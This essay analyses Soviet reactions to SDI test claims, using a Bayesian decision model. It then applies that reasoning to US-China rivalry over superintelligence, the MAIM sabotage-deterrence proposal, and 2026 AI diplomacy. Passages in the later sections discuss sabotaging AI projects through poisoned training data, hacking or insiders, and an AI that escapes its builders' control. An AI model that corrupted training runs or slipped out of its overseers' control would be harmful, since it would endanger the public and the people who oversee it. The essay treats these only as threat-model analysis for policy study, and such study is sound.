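In September 1986 SDI tested sensors and guidance by making two spacecraft collide in orbit. The spacecraft went up on the same rocket, moved apart, and observed another rocket launch before steering into each other. The test was impressive, and it was relevant to the kinetic weapons that SDI's managers came to prefer. But the experimenters had chosen both orbits, and neither spacecraft maneuvered to avoid the collision.

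### Claims for the X-ray laser

The gap between American claims and evidence was widest for the X-ray laser. Its designers at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory wanted to surround a nuclear bomb with thin rods. When the bomb exploded, its radiation would make the rods emit intense X-ray beams in the instant before the blast destroyed them. Edward Teller, a physicist who had helped invent the hydrogen bomb, promoted the idea to the Reagan administration, though historians disagree about how much he influenced the president.

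The laboratory tested the device in underground nuclear explosions in Nevada. These tests probably showed that the effect existed, as the American Physical Society's panel later accepted. In December 1983 Teller told Reagan's science adviser that the work was ready to move from science to engineering. Roy Woodruff, who ran Livermore's weapons programme, thought this claim was badly misleading. He drafted a correction, but the laboratory's director would not let him send it, and Woodruff resigned from his post in October 1985. Meanwhile, scientists at Los Alamos had found that part of the instruments that measured the beam could glow and make the laser look brighter than it was.

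The Nation's *Star Wars II*, an article hostile to missile defence, cites the journalist William Broad's verdict that the X-ray laser was largely a figment of Teller's imagination. That is a fair description of the weapon, because nobody had shown that the beam could be made bright enough or aimed at several missiles at once, but it goes too far as a description of the physics.

Moscow could detect the explosions used in American X-ray laser tests but could not measure the beams. Westwick writes that the Soviet Union's own work on military lasers, including the X-ray laser, persuaded some Soviet scientists that the threat from SDI was overstated. The military papers prepared for Gorbachev in 1986 nevertheless predicted full-scale development of X-ray lasers in the second half of the 1990s. The scientists and the military had access to much the same evidence about the American device, so their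 disagreement probably came from what they already believed or wanted.

### The allegation of a rigged test

In August 1993 the New York Times reported that Pentagon officials had rigged the successful interception of June 1984. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Congress, Soviets Fooled on ‘Star Wars,’ Paper Says*, the story relied on four unnamed former Reagan administration officials. They described a programme that was meant to feed the Soviet Union "half-truths and lies" and also misled Congress, and they claimed it had helped persuade Moscow to spend tens of billions of dollars. The Independent quoted one of them, a Pentagon scientist, as saying, "We rigged the test." He said a radio beacon guaranteed the hit. The Christian Science Monitor's *Hasty Judgment on Star Wars Test* reports that the beacon was on the target and a receiver was on the interceptor.

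Caspar Weinberger, the defence secretary at the time of the test, denied the allegation. Army officials also denied it, though Aviation Week (1993) reported that they admitted people could have misinterpreted some of their actions. Les Aspin, the new defence secretary, ordered an investigation, and Congress asked its auditors for another.

GAO's *Ballistic Missile Defense* (July 1994), a separate report from the one on laser funding, found that there had been a real deception plan, but for different flights. The Pentagon had planned to make a near miss look like a hit in the first two tests to influence Soviet perceptions and arms talks. It dropped the plan before the third test and never told Congress. The plan had not affected the outcome of either test.

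In the fourth test the interceptor, guided by its own infrared sensor, did hit and destroy the target. The target carried a beacon, which ground crews used to track it for safety, but The Eagle quotes the investigators' report as saying that the interceptor had no receiver for the beacon. Some hardware from the abandoned deception was also still on the target but did nothing.

The investigation did not entirely clear the test. The Army had made the target easier to see in infrared, and the Pentagon had not told Congress. GAO considered the change to the target reasonable because engineers were unsure how well the sensor would perform. But it made the hit weaker evidence that the interceptor could hit a real warhead, which an enemy would try to make harder to see. Later test claims were not fully reliable either. GAO's *Strategic Defense Initiative* concluded that the programme had inaccurately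 described some results of four of its seven interceptor flights between January 1990 and March 1992.

The claim that the deception cost Moscow tens of billions of dollars has little support. The first flight took place in February 1983, weeks before Reagan's speech, so the deception plan cannot have started as a way to make SDI look credible. The flight that Moscow had most reason to notice was genuine. Podvig also showed that the most expensive projects in the later Soviet response began before SDI.

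### How much belief a response requires

A simple model helps to separate what people believe from what they are willing to do. Suppose that two Soviet officials see the same American test. One had thought there was a 5 per cent chance that the technology works, and the other a 50 per cent chance. These are their priors, the probabilities they held before seeing the new evidence. Both agree that such a result is three times likelier if the technology works than if it doesn't. Each should then multiply the odds by three:

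new odds = 3 × old odds

The sceptic's odds rise from 1:19 (5 per cent) to 3:19 (about 14 per cent), and the believer's rise from 1:1 (50 per cent) to 3:1 (75 per cent). Both were right to raise their estimates, but the gap between them has grown from 45 percentage points to 61.

Suppose that a response costs C and would avert a loss L if the technology works, which has probability p. The response saves p × L on average, so it is worthwhile when p is greater than C/L. Both officials should favour the response when C/L is 5 per cent, but only the believer should when it is 50 per cent. The sceptic would need to see three independent results of this kind to raise his or her estimate of p above 50 per cent.

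Lambeth and Lewis give figures of $12 billion for improving Soviet missiles and perhaps ten times as much for a Soviet defence. If Soviet leaders would have paid $240 billion to avoid the harm (an invented figure), the threshold would be roughly 5 per cent for improving the missiles and 50 per cent for building a defence. The sceptic and the believer would agree to improve the missiles and disagree only about building a Soviet SDI. Disagreement about feasibility therefore matters most when a response is expensive. It also matters when a response is dangerous, because C includes the risk of provoking a war or a new arms race.

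The model makes strong assumptions. The technology either works or it doesn't, and the response prevents the whole loss if the technology works and is useless otherwise. If the response prevented only half the loss, the probability needed to justify it would double. The officials compare average costs and losses, and their rival does not react. They have to decide at once, although in practice a government can pay for research and decide on deployment later. The model also assumes that the people who make the decision bear its costs, which was often untrue in Moscow.

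It also assumes that the evidence is genuine. Say an interceptor hits its target in 60 per cent of tests if the technology works and 20 per cent if it doesn't, which gives the ratio of three. If the Americans fake a hit after half of their misses, Moscow will see hits in 80 per cent of tests if the technology works and 60 per cent if it doesn't. The ratio falls to four-thirds, and an official who knows about the faking should raise his estimate that the technology works only from 5 per cent to just under 7. This deception works only on people who don't suspect it, and those who do should also give less weight to the genuine hits.

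Repeated reports about SDI may have misled Moscow more than faking did. The Arms Control Association's *Mutually Assured Misperception on SDI* reports that from 1985 about ten cables a day on political, military and technical matters passed through Kataev's Central Committee office. Between 30 and 40 per cent of them, or more than 1,000 a year, dealt with SDI and missile defence. Kataev thought the spies were lazy and often just sent press clippings as intelligence.

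If an American claim triples an official's odds, his probability should rise from 5 per cent to 14. But if five cables repeat the claim and he treats each as new evidence, he will multiply his odds by 243, and his probability will rise to 93 per cent. There is no way of knowing whether anyone in Moscow made exactly this mistake. But Kataev believed that the agents and military analysts were most afraid of underestimating the threat, and since nobody could say for certain that SDI would fail, they reported that it might work. He also wondered whether the Americans were leaking so much on purpose.

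Jervis described a related mistake in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976). People fit new information into what they already believe, which is often sensible because most evidence is ambiguous. They go wrong when they count a fact as support for their own view without noticing that it fits the opposite view equally well. In the model, such a fact has a ratio of one and should not change anyone's mind. The secrecy around the X-ray laser is an example, because the Americans would have kept the tests secret whether the weapon was nearly ready or years away.

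### American tests and Soviet decisions in order

The dates give observed progress a poor record as an explanation.

| Date | American event | Soviet decision |
|---|---|---|
| March 1983 | Reagan's speech | Public protests, and a scientific commission on beam weapons |
| June 1984 | Interceptor hits a mock warhead | None that Podvig connects with it |
| November 1984 | Anti-satellite missile flies, without attacking a satellite | Development of a similar missile, two weeks later |
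| July 1985 | No major interception since June 1984 | Large research programme on missile defence and space weapons |
| September 1985 | Laser destroys a missile stage on the ground; anti-satellite missile hits a satellite | None that Podvig connects with them |
| September 1986 | Two SDI spacecraft collide in orbit | Faster work on countermeasures, ordered in October after the Reykjavik summit |
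| 1987 | SDI continues, with more emphasis on kinetic weapons | Cheaper countermeasures approved, and work on laser spacecraft stopped |

The largest Soviet research programme came before the most visually striking SDI tests. After those tests, Moscow moved towards cheaper responses and let much of the expensive programme lapse. It was therefore probably not reacting mainly to demonstrated success.

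The Soviet copy of the American anti-satellite missile is the best case for the other side. The Americans tested the missile on 13 November 1984, the American magazine Aviation Week & Space Technology reported the test on the 19th, and the Soviet government acted on the 27th. Two weeks was too short to plan such a weapon from nothing, so the test was more likely the final prompt to act on a proposal that the designers had ready. The American work on the missile was also enough reason for the Soviets to copy it, even though it had not yet hit a satellite.

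The timing of Soviet decisions fits a response to visible American effort better than a response to visible technical success. Podvig finds that internal Soviet estimates began to consider SDI specifically in about 1985. By then, Washington had set up an office to run the programme and asked for a large increase in its budget. Podvig thinks it unsurprising that nobody in Moscow grasped the scale of the programme in 1983, since it did not formally exist until 1984. Soviet planners could have been reacting to the money and organisation they could observe, without learning anything new about whether the weapons would work.

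But much changed in Moscow in 1985. Gorbachev took power in March, the ministries finished combining their proposals, and the American debate about abandoning the SALT II limits made existing treaties look fragile. The flood of cables that Kataev remembered also dates from that year. The cables may have alarmed the leaders, or the leaders' alarm may have led agents to send more of them. With a single case, the dates can rule out some explanations but can't show how much each of the others contributed.

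### Four explanations

If Soviet leaders thought SDI would probably work, they should have treated it as urgent from the start, paid for expensive responses and become more worried as tests improved. Yet the Military-Industrial Commission said nothing about Reagan's proposal in the third quarter of 1983. The research programme of 1985 included no commitment to deploy anything, and none of the plans for a Soviet shield in space survived for long.

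Reykjavik is better evidence that belief in the defence's feasibility influenced Soviet decisions. Gorbachev gave up deep cuts in nuclear weapons rather than accept American tests in space, and under the model, views about feasibility should matter most when a response requires such a large sacrifice. His military advisers had also just given him a flattering picture of the American programme. But the agreement would have raised the potential loss too, since a mediocre defence is more dangerous to a country that has halved its arsenal, so he could have refused while thinking that the defence would probably fail.

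Jervis found that governments tend to see a rival as more centralised and coordinated than it is. Soviet officials saw the new American missiles and SDI as parts of one plan, but the Army had begun work on its interceptor under President Carter, the anti-satellite missile was part of a separate programme, and Reagan's speech surprised much of his own government. Soviet officials may therefore have overestimated how coordinated American policy was more than they overestimated American technology.

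Even a leadership that saw only a small chance of SDI working would have paid for inexpensive measures against it if it thought the possible loss was enormous. Such a leadership would be expected to prefer research to deployment, keep its options open and turn to countermeasures once it had worked out their cost. This explains more of the Soviet weapons record than a belief that SDI would work does. It also explains why the reports that doubted beam weapons recommended more research on them.

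A planning memorandum of January 1987, which Podvig found in Kataev's papers, shows officials thinking in this way. It covered four possible futures. In the first, both countries kept to the SALT II and ABM treaties. In the second, the United States left the ABM Treaty and the Soviet Union then left SALT II. The third combined the ABM Treaty with a 50 per cent cut in offensive forces. In the fourth, both countries made the cut and the United States then withdrew from all the treaties. The planners wanted forces that would be adequate in all four, so they did not have to decide which was most likely. The fourth was close to what Gorbachev had feared at Reykjavik.

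Insurance also explains why Soviet demands could soften without news of American technical setbacks. Once the Soviet Union had workable countermeasures, even a successful SDI would do it less harm (a lower L). Holding up an arms agreement to stop SDI was then harder to justify, even for someone who thought SDI just as likely to work as before. This fits the September 1989 decision on strategic weapons but not the February 1987 decision on intermediate-range missiles, which came before the countermeasure plans were finished.

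The main difficulty for this explanation is the programme of July 1985. A government insuring itself against SDI would look first for the cheapest countermeasures, and the usual Soviet ones were already familiar from the public debate. The Soviet leadership instead approved an array of beam weapons, space mines and orbiting battle stations, and took two years to arrive at something cheaper.

**Defence-industry interest.** The ministries gain from a programme whether or not the American technology works, and the state pays most of the cost. C is therefore small or even negative for them, and p hardly matters. They could be expected to propose what their own design bureaus could build, relabel existing projects and ignore sceptical reports, and they did all three in 1985. Podvig writes that the industry was enthusiastic about SDI when political and military leaders were not, but his evidence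 for the enthusiasm is two interviews with chief designers almost 20 years later. The contents of the programme are stronger evidence, because much of it was older work under a new heading.

The industry's interest does not explain the timing so well. The ministries would have benefited from an answer to SDI as much in 1983 as in 1985, yet their coordinating body had none on its agenda from July to September 1983. They may have needed time to prepare proposals, or a larger American budget to cite. The industry's interest also does not explain why Soviet diplomats tried so hard to stop SDI, since a successful ban would have removed the ministries' best argument for new money. And political leaders let the laser spacecraft project lapse in 1987, against the wishes of its builders.

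If Moscow exaggerated its fears of SDI to win concessions, its public alarm should have exceeded its private concern, and its negotiators should have been willing to trade something for limits on the program. The evidence from 1983 fits the first expectation, since Moscow warned loudly about SDI in public while its planning documents did not mention it. But Podvig found no sign in the documents that Moscow ever considered such a trade.

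A weapon is also useful in bargaining only if the other side can see it, but Moscow disguised its laser spacecraft as a scientific mission and kept American visitors away from its laser range until 1989. In 1990 the industry did defend one anti-satellite system as a possible bargaining chip, but it was then trying to save the project from the Foreign Ministry. Gorbachev's private question to his advisers in March 1986 is also hard to explain as a show for the Americans, since none were present.

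These explanations apply to different people and different decisions. Bargaining and doctrine best explain the protests of 1983. Industrial interest explains most of the contents of the 1985 programme, and the wish for insurance explains why a leadership with sceptical advisers approved it. Belief in the technology is most plausible as an explanation of Soviet decisions at Reykjavik. Observed progress in American weapons is not the best explanation of any of these decisions, except perhaps the decision to copy the American anti-satellite missile.

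Podvig also thinks Soviet political leaders tried to restrict SDI partly because they could not otherwise resist pressure from their own defence industry. They were not confident that they could control the industry, which wanted a large programme like SDI and might well have deployed parts of it. A leader with this worry would have wanted SDI stopped even if he was sure the American weapons would never work, because the Soviet ministries would go on building their own for as long as the Americans kept trying.

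## Beliefs about feasibility in the rivalry over advanced AI

Governments that judge a rival's work on artificial intelligence face a problem much like the one SDI posed for Moscow. Experts disagree about whether anyone can build superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all cognitive tasks, and about what would happen if someone did. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) predicts that states will not wait for the experts to agree, and that if one state makes a bid for superintelligence, its rivals will sabotage the project. Sabotage would be far more dangerous than the Soviet responses to SDI, which were diplomacy, research and weapons for use in a war.

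### The argument for sabotage

Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang is Meta's chief AI officer. They think a rival's superintelligence would be a threat whether or not the rival could control it. A state that controlled it could invent weapons faster than other states could counter them. Their examples are cyberweapons that could destroy a country's infrastructure, methods of finding submarines and mobile missile launchers, and a missile defence that would remove the victim's ability to strike back. The last two together are close to what Andropov accused Reagan of seeking in 1983. A state that lost control of its superintelligence could endanger every country.

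Hendrycks and colleagues expect the danger to grow quickly once AI systems take over all the work of designing their successors, which they call an intelligence recursion. In their example, an AI researcher works 100 times as fast as a human, and its owner makes 10,000 copies, which together do the work of a million people. They argue that even a tenfold speedup would fit a decade of progress into a year. A small lead could then become a large one, because a country that began its recursion six months before another would make what used to be five years of progress before the other began.

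A worried rival could escalate in stages. Its spies could read the developers' messages, and its hackers or paid insiders could corrupt the training data or make chips fail. It could openly attack a data centre's cooling or power supply, or destroy the building with missiles, though Hendrycks and colleagues think missiles are probably unnecessary. They also think a developer could not prevent all this. An underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, push the project's cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars, and still be vulnerable to hackers and insiders.

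"Superintelligence Strategy" concludes that no state can expect to finish a bid for AI dominance, because its rivals will disable the project first. The paper calls this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) and argues that it already exists between the leading AI powers.

The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction, but the two work differently. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, explain that nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, whereas MAIM disables a project before it succeeds. They compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. A developer can be deterred without knowing who would sabotage its project, as long as it expects somebody to.

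Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that states make this standoff safer by telling rivals in advance which actions would provoke which response, putting data centres far from cities, and allowing inspections. They also take as a model the 1972 ABM Treaty, in which the superpowers agreed to stay vulnerable to each other's missiles. AI powers could similarly agree not to fortify their data centres, since even rumours of fortification might cause alarm.

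### Four beliefs behind the threat

A government would have to believe four things before it risked serious sabotage: that superintelligence is feasible, that it is near, that it would be decisive, and that the rival is close enough to reach it well ahead of everyone else. A government that doubted any one of these could see no reason to attack.

The main evidence for feasibility is the steady improvement of AI systems as developers use more computing power to train them. Hendrycks and colleagues cite analyses that found a correlation of over 95 per cent between computing power and performance. This is good evidence that larger systems will do better on the same kinds of test, but much weaker evidence that the improvement will continue as far as superintelligence, or do so soon.

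Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* examines what China's leaders would have to believe if the United States were ahead. Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, writes that a larger share of influential people in China than in the United States seem to doubt that large language models, the text-trained systems behind today's chatbots, will lead to superintelligence. If so, Beijing might ignore an American project that was about to succeed. But he offers no survey to support the comparison, and he guesses that China's awareness will grow as AI becomes more capable. Hendrycks and Khoja say we should assume that Chinese analysts are as alert to the danger as American ones, which may be prudent for an American planner but is not evidence of what anyone in Beijing thinks.

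Delaney also doubts that superintelligence would easily overcome nuclear weapons. A country can keep its missile control systems off outside networks, and an attempt to disable its whole arsenal would probably miss some weapons. Dozens of warheads might survive, enough to make the attacker hesitate. American critics of the Soviet first-strike argument relied on the same point.

Hendrycks and Khoja report an objection by Delaney and his colleague Peter Wildeford that the United States and China are probably only months apart, so the country behind might copy each advance instead of attacking. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a recursion could turn those months into a decisive lead. Their answer works only if the speedup is large and the country behind cannot steal the new system or start its own recursion soon afterwards.

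Delaney estimates the probability of each step in the argument. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If China did expect this, he gives a 60 per cent chance that it would delay American AI development by at least six months through sabotage, and if that happened, a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down. The product is about 25 per cent. The estimates are one analyst's judgement, but they show how several fairly likely steps can combine into an unlikely outcome. He also notes that China would be less willing to attack if it expected the United States to retaliate, so the last two estimates are connected.

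### How well a rival can see

The threat of sabotage also requires each government to know roughly what the other is building. Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that neither the United States nor China can be confident that it knows. They can count chips and data centres, but better algorithms may matter as much and are much harder to see. Each government also has several companies to watch, often working at more than one site. A breakthrough might come too fast for spies to report it.

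His best example is DeepSeek-R1, a model that a Chinese company released in January 2025. It needed much less money and equipment than comparable American systems, and senior officials in two administrations said it had surprised them. Anyone who judged Chinese progress by counting chips would have underestimated it.

Arnold worries about errors in both directions. The United States might see China stockpiling advanced chips for a national cloud-computing service and mistake this for a race to superintelligence. It might also miss a new design that really was dangerous. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that the rival is about to begin a recursion, and that intelligence agencies will raise the alarm 80 per cent of the time if it is and 10 per cent of the time if it isn't. About seven alarms in ten would then be false. These numbers are invented, but any agency looking for a rare event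 will have this difficulty unless its false alarms are even rarer than the event.

The Pentagon's abandoned plan to fake a hit was meant to make Moscow overestimate an interceptor. In a rivalry over advanced AI, a state that feared sabotage would have the opposite incentive. Arnold points out that China might spread false information to seem less advanced than it was. A government that suspected this would not easily be reassured by signs that its rival was struggling.

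Even successful spying could cause trouble, because an agent who learns how advanced a system is may also be able to steal it. The country being watched can't easily tell whether the spy came to monitor the project or to copy it.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor information and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. This is true, but a policy of attacking projects that look threatening makes each mistake more harmful. Their proposal for inspections is a better answer because it would reduce the mistakes themselves. In one version, AI systems would check a data centre and report only whether it was following the rules, without revealing the owner's secrets. Hendrycks and colleagues call this "speculative but increasingly plausible", so no one can yet rely on it for security.

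### Whether the threat would stop anyone

Iskander Rehman and two colleagues at RAND, the American research institute, doubt that the threat of sabotage would deter a determined developer. Hendrycks and Khoja quote them as arguing that a state might as well try, since it would lose about as much by stopping its own project as by having it sabotaged.

Suppose that superintelligence is worth 1,000 to a state and that the project costs 100. If sabotage stops 80 per cent of such projects, trying is still worth 100 on average (a fifth of 1,000, minus the cost). Trying would produce an average loss only if sabotage stopped more than 90 per cent of projects. Deterrence therefore requires very reliable sabotage or some further punishment for trying.

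Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the developer would have to spend heavily on protection. If this doubled the project's cost to 200, sabotage would need to stop only 80 per cent, though the protection would also make sabotage less likely to work. They add that a state that kept going after repeated warnings would reveal its hostile intentions, and others could then take stronger measures. That may be right, but by then the threat would have failed to deter and the two countries would be closer to war.

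They also argue that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't prevent superintelligence. It might push a state away from the riskiest methods, such as a full recursion, or give it a reason to accept inspections. This claim is more modest and easier to defend than the claim that no state can finish a bid for dominance.

Critics also complain that nobody has defined what would provoke an attack. Chipmaking, data centres and automated research can all grow gradually, so there may be no obvious moment to intervene. Hendrycks and Khoja propose a recursion as the clearest line. They also argue that vague threats can deter, since no country has tested how large a cyberattack on the American power grid would bring a nuclear response. Delaney makes a similar point about Russian aircraft near NATO territory. In both examples, the two sides would recognise the act as an attack or intrusion, whereas a company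 that automates its own research may not consider that hostile.

The speed of a recursion also matters. David Abecassis, another critic, thinks it might reach superintelligence in days or weeks, which would leave no time for warnings. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections give months or years, and Delaney also thinks this is more likely than a sudden jump. He adds that if progress is too slow, the leader may never get far enough ahead for sabotage to seem necessary. MAIM works best at intermediate speeds, when the leader's progress alarms its rivals but leaves them time to notice and respond.

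### What Washington and Beijing said in 2026

Official language in 2026 is a poor guide to what the American and Chinese governments believe about superintelligence. After Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in September, the White House said they had agreed to call artificial intelligence "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Trump prefers this name for all AI, including the systems people already use, so an American official who talks about "SI" may have no opinion on whether machines will soon surpass humans. China did not adopt the term. Its foreign ministry said it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*.

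Trump has treated the technology mostly as a source of American strength. Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents* reports that he asked American companies not to slow down, so the United States could stay ahead of China, and that he has consistently dismissed fears of a threat to humanity. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that he called the technology "almost completely good", though with "some bad elements", at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November.

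Others in the United States take nearly the opposite view. On 22 November Wang, one of the three who proposed MAIM, published an essay, "Superintelligence is Arriving". He found it hard to imagine humanity keeping control of a system a thousand times more capable than people in every field. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, shared the essay and called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. Arnold had written in August 2025 that credible forecasts put superintelligence as early as 2027. People in Washington therefore disagree about whether there is a danger at all and when it might arrive.

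Xi's public statements are more cautious but don't show how close he thinks superintelligence is. In Shenzhen he said China and the United States should guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control, according to the Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). A leader could say this whether he expected superintelligence next year or never. Arnold notes that China's leading AI companies talk about national leadership in AI by 2030, while the main American ones openly name general or superhuman intelligence as their goal. This is consistent with greater scepticism in China, but Chinese companies may just be using the language their government prefers.

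A government's actions are better evidence of its beliefs when they require some sacrifice. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. The US government was willing to irritate China and lose American companies some business in order to limit China's computing power. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts saw the new rules as a test of the détente. But a government might impose such rules to protect a commercial or military lead without expecting superintelligence.

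China's chip purchases are also hard to interpret. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said China had ordered few of the H200 chips it was allowed to buy because it was trying to develop its own. He thought China was "probably many years behind", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Bessent had an interest, though, in presenting American controls as a success. A government that expected a decisive breakthrough within a year or two would have reason to buy every good chip it could get. Beijing may therefore expect a longer competition, or it may fear depending on a supplier that Washington can cut off.

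### The dialogue announced in September

The American and Chinese governments held their first discussion of AI during trade negotiations in September, according to China's commerce ministry (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication*, 2026). Bessent and the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng led it (United Daily News, *中美人工智慧對話 登場*). After the Washington summit, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The governments also agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The Greek technology site InfoCom (2026) pointed out that they had not specified which incidents would justify using it or what information they would share.

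Bessent described the plans in more detail on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes him as saying the dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to compare methods of testing advanced models before release. He had earlier mentioned possible talks on uncontrollable AI agents and on non-state groups obtaining cyber or biological weapons, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

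After the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November, Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military decision that uses AI. VOA notes that neither government put this in a written statement. The governments set the next round of the dialogue for 27 November, and shortly beforehand the legal scholar Gilad Abiri, writing in Caixin (2026), urged them to discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. China's foreign ministry said in Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) that China wants the United Nations to remain the main forum for governing AI.

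Most of these topics are dangers that both countries share. Bessent's public remarks don't mention what either government would do if it thought the other was about to build superintelligence, which is the question that matters most for MAIM. An exchange of testing methods might still help, since a government can interpret its rival's results better if it knows how the rival measures dangerous abilities. Reagan's offer of "open laboratories" had a similar purpose, but Gorbachev wanted limits on the tests themselves.

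The public record of these months doesn't support the claim by Hendrycks and colleagues that MAIM already exists. In public, the two governments talked, competed and restricted chips. This doesn't refute the claim, because covert sabotage might leave no public trace.

### What the rivalry shares with SDI

Hendrycks and colleagues use SDI to make a different point, citing the expensive programme's failure to produce an impermeable defence as a sign that offence tends to keep its advantage. The comparison here with Moscow's reaction is an inference from the Soviet record and is not taken from them or their critics.

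Partial success is dangerous in both cases. A mediocre missile defence might have stopped the few Soviet warheads left after an American first strike. An AI system well short of superintelligence might help a country disable a rival's power grid or build better drones. Hendrycks and colleagues call this smaller advantage "subnuclear dominance" because it would leave the rival's nuclear weapons intact. A Chinese official who doubts that superintelligence is feasible could still fear it, much as Soviet sceptics feared an imperfect defence. But the smaller advantage would not by itself justify the extreme responses they predict, because their argument for such responses depends on the threat of complete domination.

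A failed AI project could also endanger the rival, as a failed SDI would not have. If SDI's lasers never worked, Moscow stood to lose little beyond what it spent on countering them. An AI project could fail by producing a superintelligence that its builders couldn't control, which might harm the rival as much as its owner.

Offence and defence are at least as hard to tell apart in AI as they were in SDI, where the same laser might burn a missile or a city. A data centre can switch from running a medical service to training a cyberweapon with little visible change from outside. Protective measures are ambiguous too, because a company that secured its systems against criminals could look to Beijing as if it was preparing a bid for dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues want developers to guard their systems against theft by terrorists, but they also want rivals to be able to see into one another's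 projects and disable them. Delaney says that supporters of MAIM might even advise developers not to adopt the highest level of cybersecurity.

Soviet weapons ministries gained from alarm about SDI because they could propose space weapons of their own. AI companies can similarly use a foreign rival to argue for more money, more electricity or fewer rules. Bessent has said that American laboratories must keep their lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Intelligence and military cyber agencies also stand to gain, and Hendrycks and Khoja remark that these agencies need little excuse to spy on a rival's AI or prepare attacks on its data centres. But Trump, unlike the Soviet ministries, has reason to play down the danger of the technology while stressing the danger of losing to China.

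These interests mostly favour building more AI rather than destroying the rival's. The Soviet leadership approved a large programme of its own in 1985, two years before it settled on cheaper countermeasures. If governments behave similarly with AI, they will usually respond to a frightening report about a rival by expanding their own programmes. Sabotage would be more attractive to a country that couldn't compete, which is why Delaney thinks Russia may have more reason than China to attempt it.

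SDI could be countered cheaply, at least in theory, and sabotaging AI can also be cheap. Hendrycks and colleagues think that a single unknown flaw in office software or a phone would be enough to spy on most companies. But Soviet decoys would have threatened nobody until a war began, while an attack on a data centre is a hostile act even in peacetime. The closest AI equivalent of the Soviet countermeasures may be to protect nuclear forces from new methods of attack, for example by isolating their control systems. That would preserve the ability to retaliate without harming anyone's AI project, though it would not help against economic domination or an AI that nobody controlled.

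### When sabotage would be worth the risk

The rule that made cheap responses to SDI sensible even for sceptics is that an action is worthwhile when the probability of the threat is greater than the expected loss from acting divided by the loss the action would avert. For sabotage, the largest expected loss comes from the risk of war, and the others are small enough to ignore. The example below assumes that a war would be as bad as domination by the rival, and that sabotage would avert only half the loss from domination because it delays a project without ending it. These are the thresholds for several invented risks of war.

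| Action | Assumed risk of war | Probability of the threat needed to justify it |
|---|---|---|
| Secretly spoiling a training run | 1 per cent | 2 per cent |
| Openly attacking data centres by computer | 5 per cent | 10 per cent |
| Destroying data centres with missiles | 20 per cent | 40 per cent |

The threat is real only if all four beliefs are true, so their probabilities multiply. An official who gives each belief a 50 per cent chance, assuming the others are true, should put the threat at about 6 per cent. Under this rule, that would justify secret sabotage but not an open cyberattack. At 60 per cent for each belief, the threat is about 13 per cent likely, which would also justify the cyberattack. At 80 per cent, it is about 41 per cent likely, which is just enough to justify a missile strike. Officials who differ fairly little on each belief can therefore disagree about whether the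 threat justifies only a minor covert operation or an act of war.

This gives some support to Hendrycks and colleagues' argument for the milder forms of sabotage, which even a sceptical government might consider, but it counts against their argument for the severe forms, which would require confidence in all four beliefs at once. If a war would be twice as bad as domination, the threshold for a missile strike rises to 80 per cent, and a nuclear war could easily be more than twice as bad. The assumed risks are the least reliable part of the calculation, because nobody has observed how a nuclear power responds when a rival sabotages its most valuable industry.

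Chip restrictions and diplomatic talks carry much less risk of war than an attack on a data centre. A government could reasonably choose both even if it gave superintelligence only a small chance, just as Soviet leaders could fund research on missile defence without expecting SDI to work. American and Chinese policy in late 2026 therefore doesn't require either government to believe strongly in superintelligence.

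The calculation is harder when a government thinks it is running out of time to act. Moscow could wait to see what SDI became, because most Soviet countermeasures would still have worked after the Americans deployed a defence. But a rival's superintelligence, once finished, might be able to block any sabotage. Unlike Soviet leaders, a government facing that prospect has a reason to act on weak evidence, and early false alarms become much more dangerous.

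### Where AI differs from SDI

The evidence about AI is much better than the evidence Moscow had about SDI. Soviet officials had to judge beam weapons that never came close to use, mostly from speeches, budgets and a few staged tests. Companies sell AI systems to the public, so anyone can measure what they do. These systems have recently passed tests that sceptics considered hard. Hendrycks and colleagues reported in 2025 that some outperformed experts on many virology tests. Such results are much stronger evidence of what AI can do than a laser destroying a missile stage on the ground was of SDI's feasibility.

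Soviet scientists doubted American lasers partly because their own had failed for years, whereas Chinese developers have already built competitive AI models. They can test the methods that American companies use and see whether the results keep improving, which should make China less likely to badly misjudge present American systems. A large misjudgement is still possible, since DeepSeek surprised Washington even though the United States had the same kind of experience.

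AI developers also don't face SDI's hardest technical problem, an enemy determined to defeat the system. Soviet commentators contrasted SDI with the Moon landings, where no opponent was trying to make the project fail. Training an AI system is more like the Moon landings in this respect, though sabotage would give developers an opponent.

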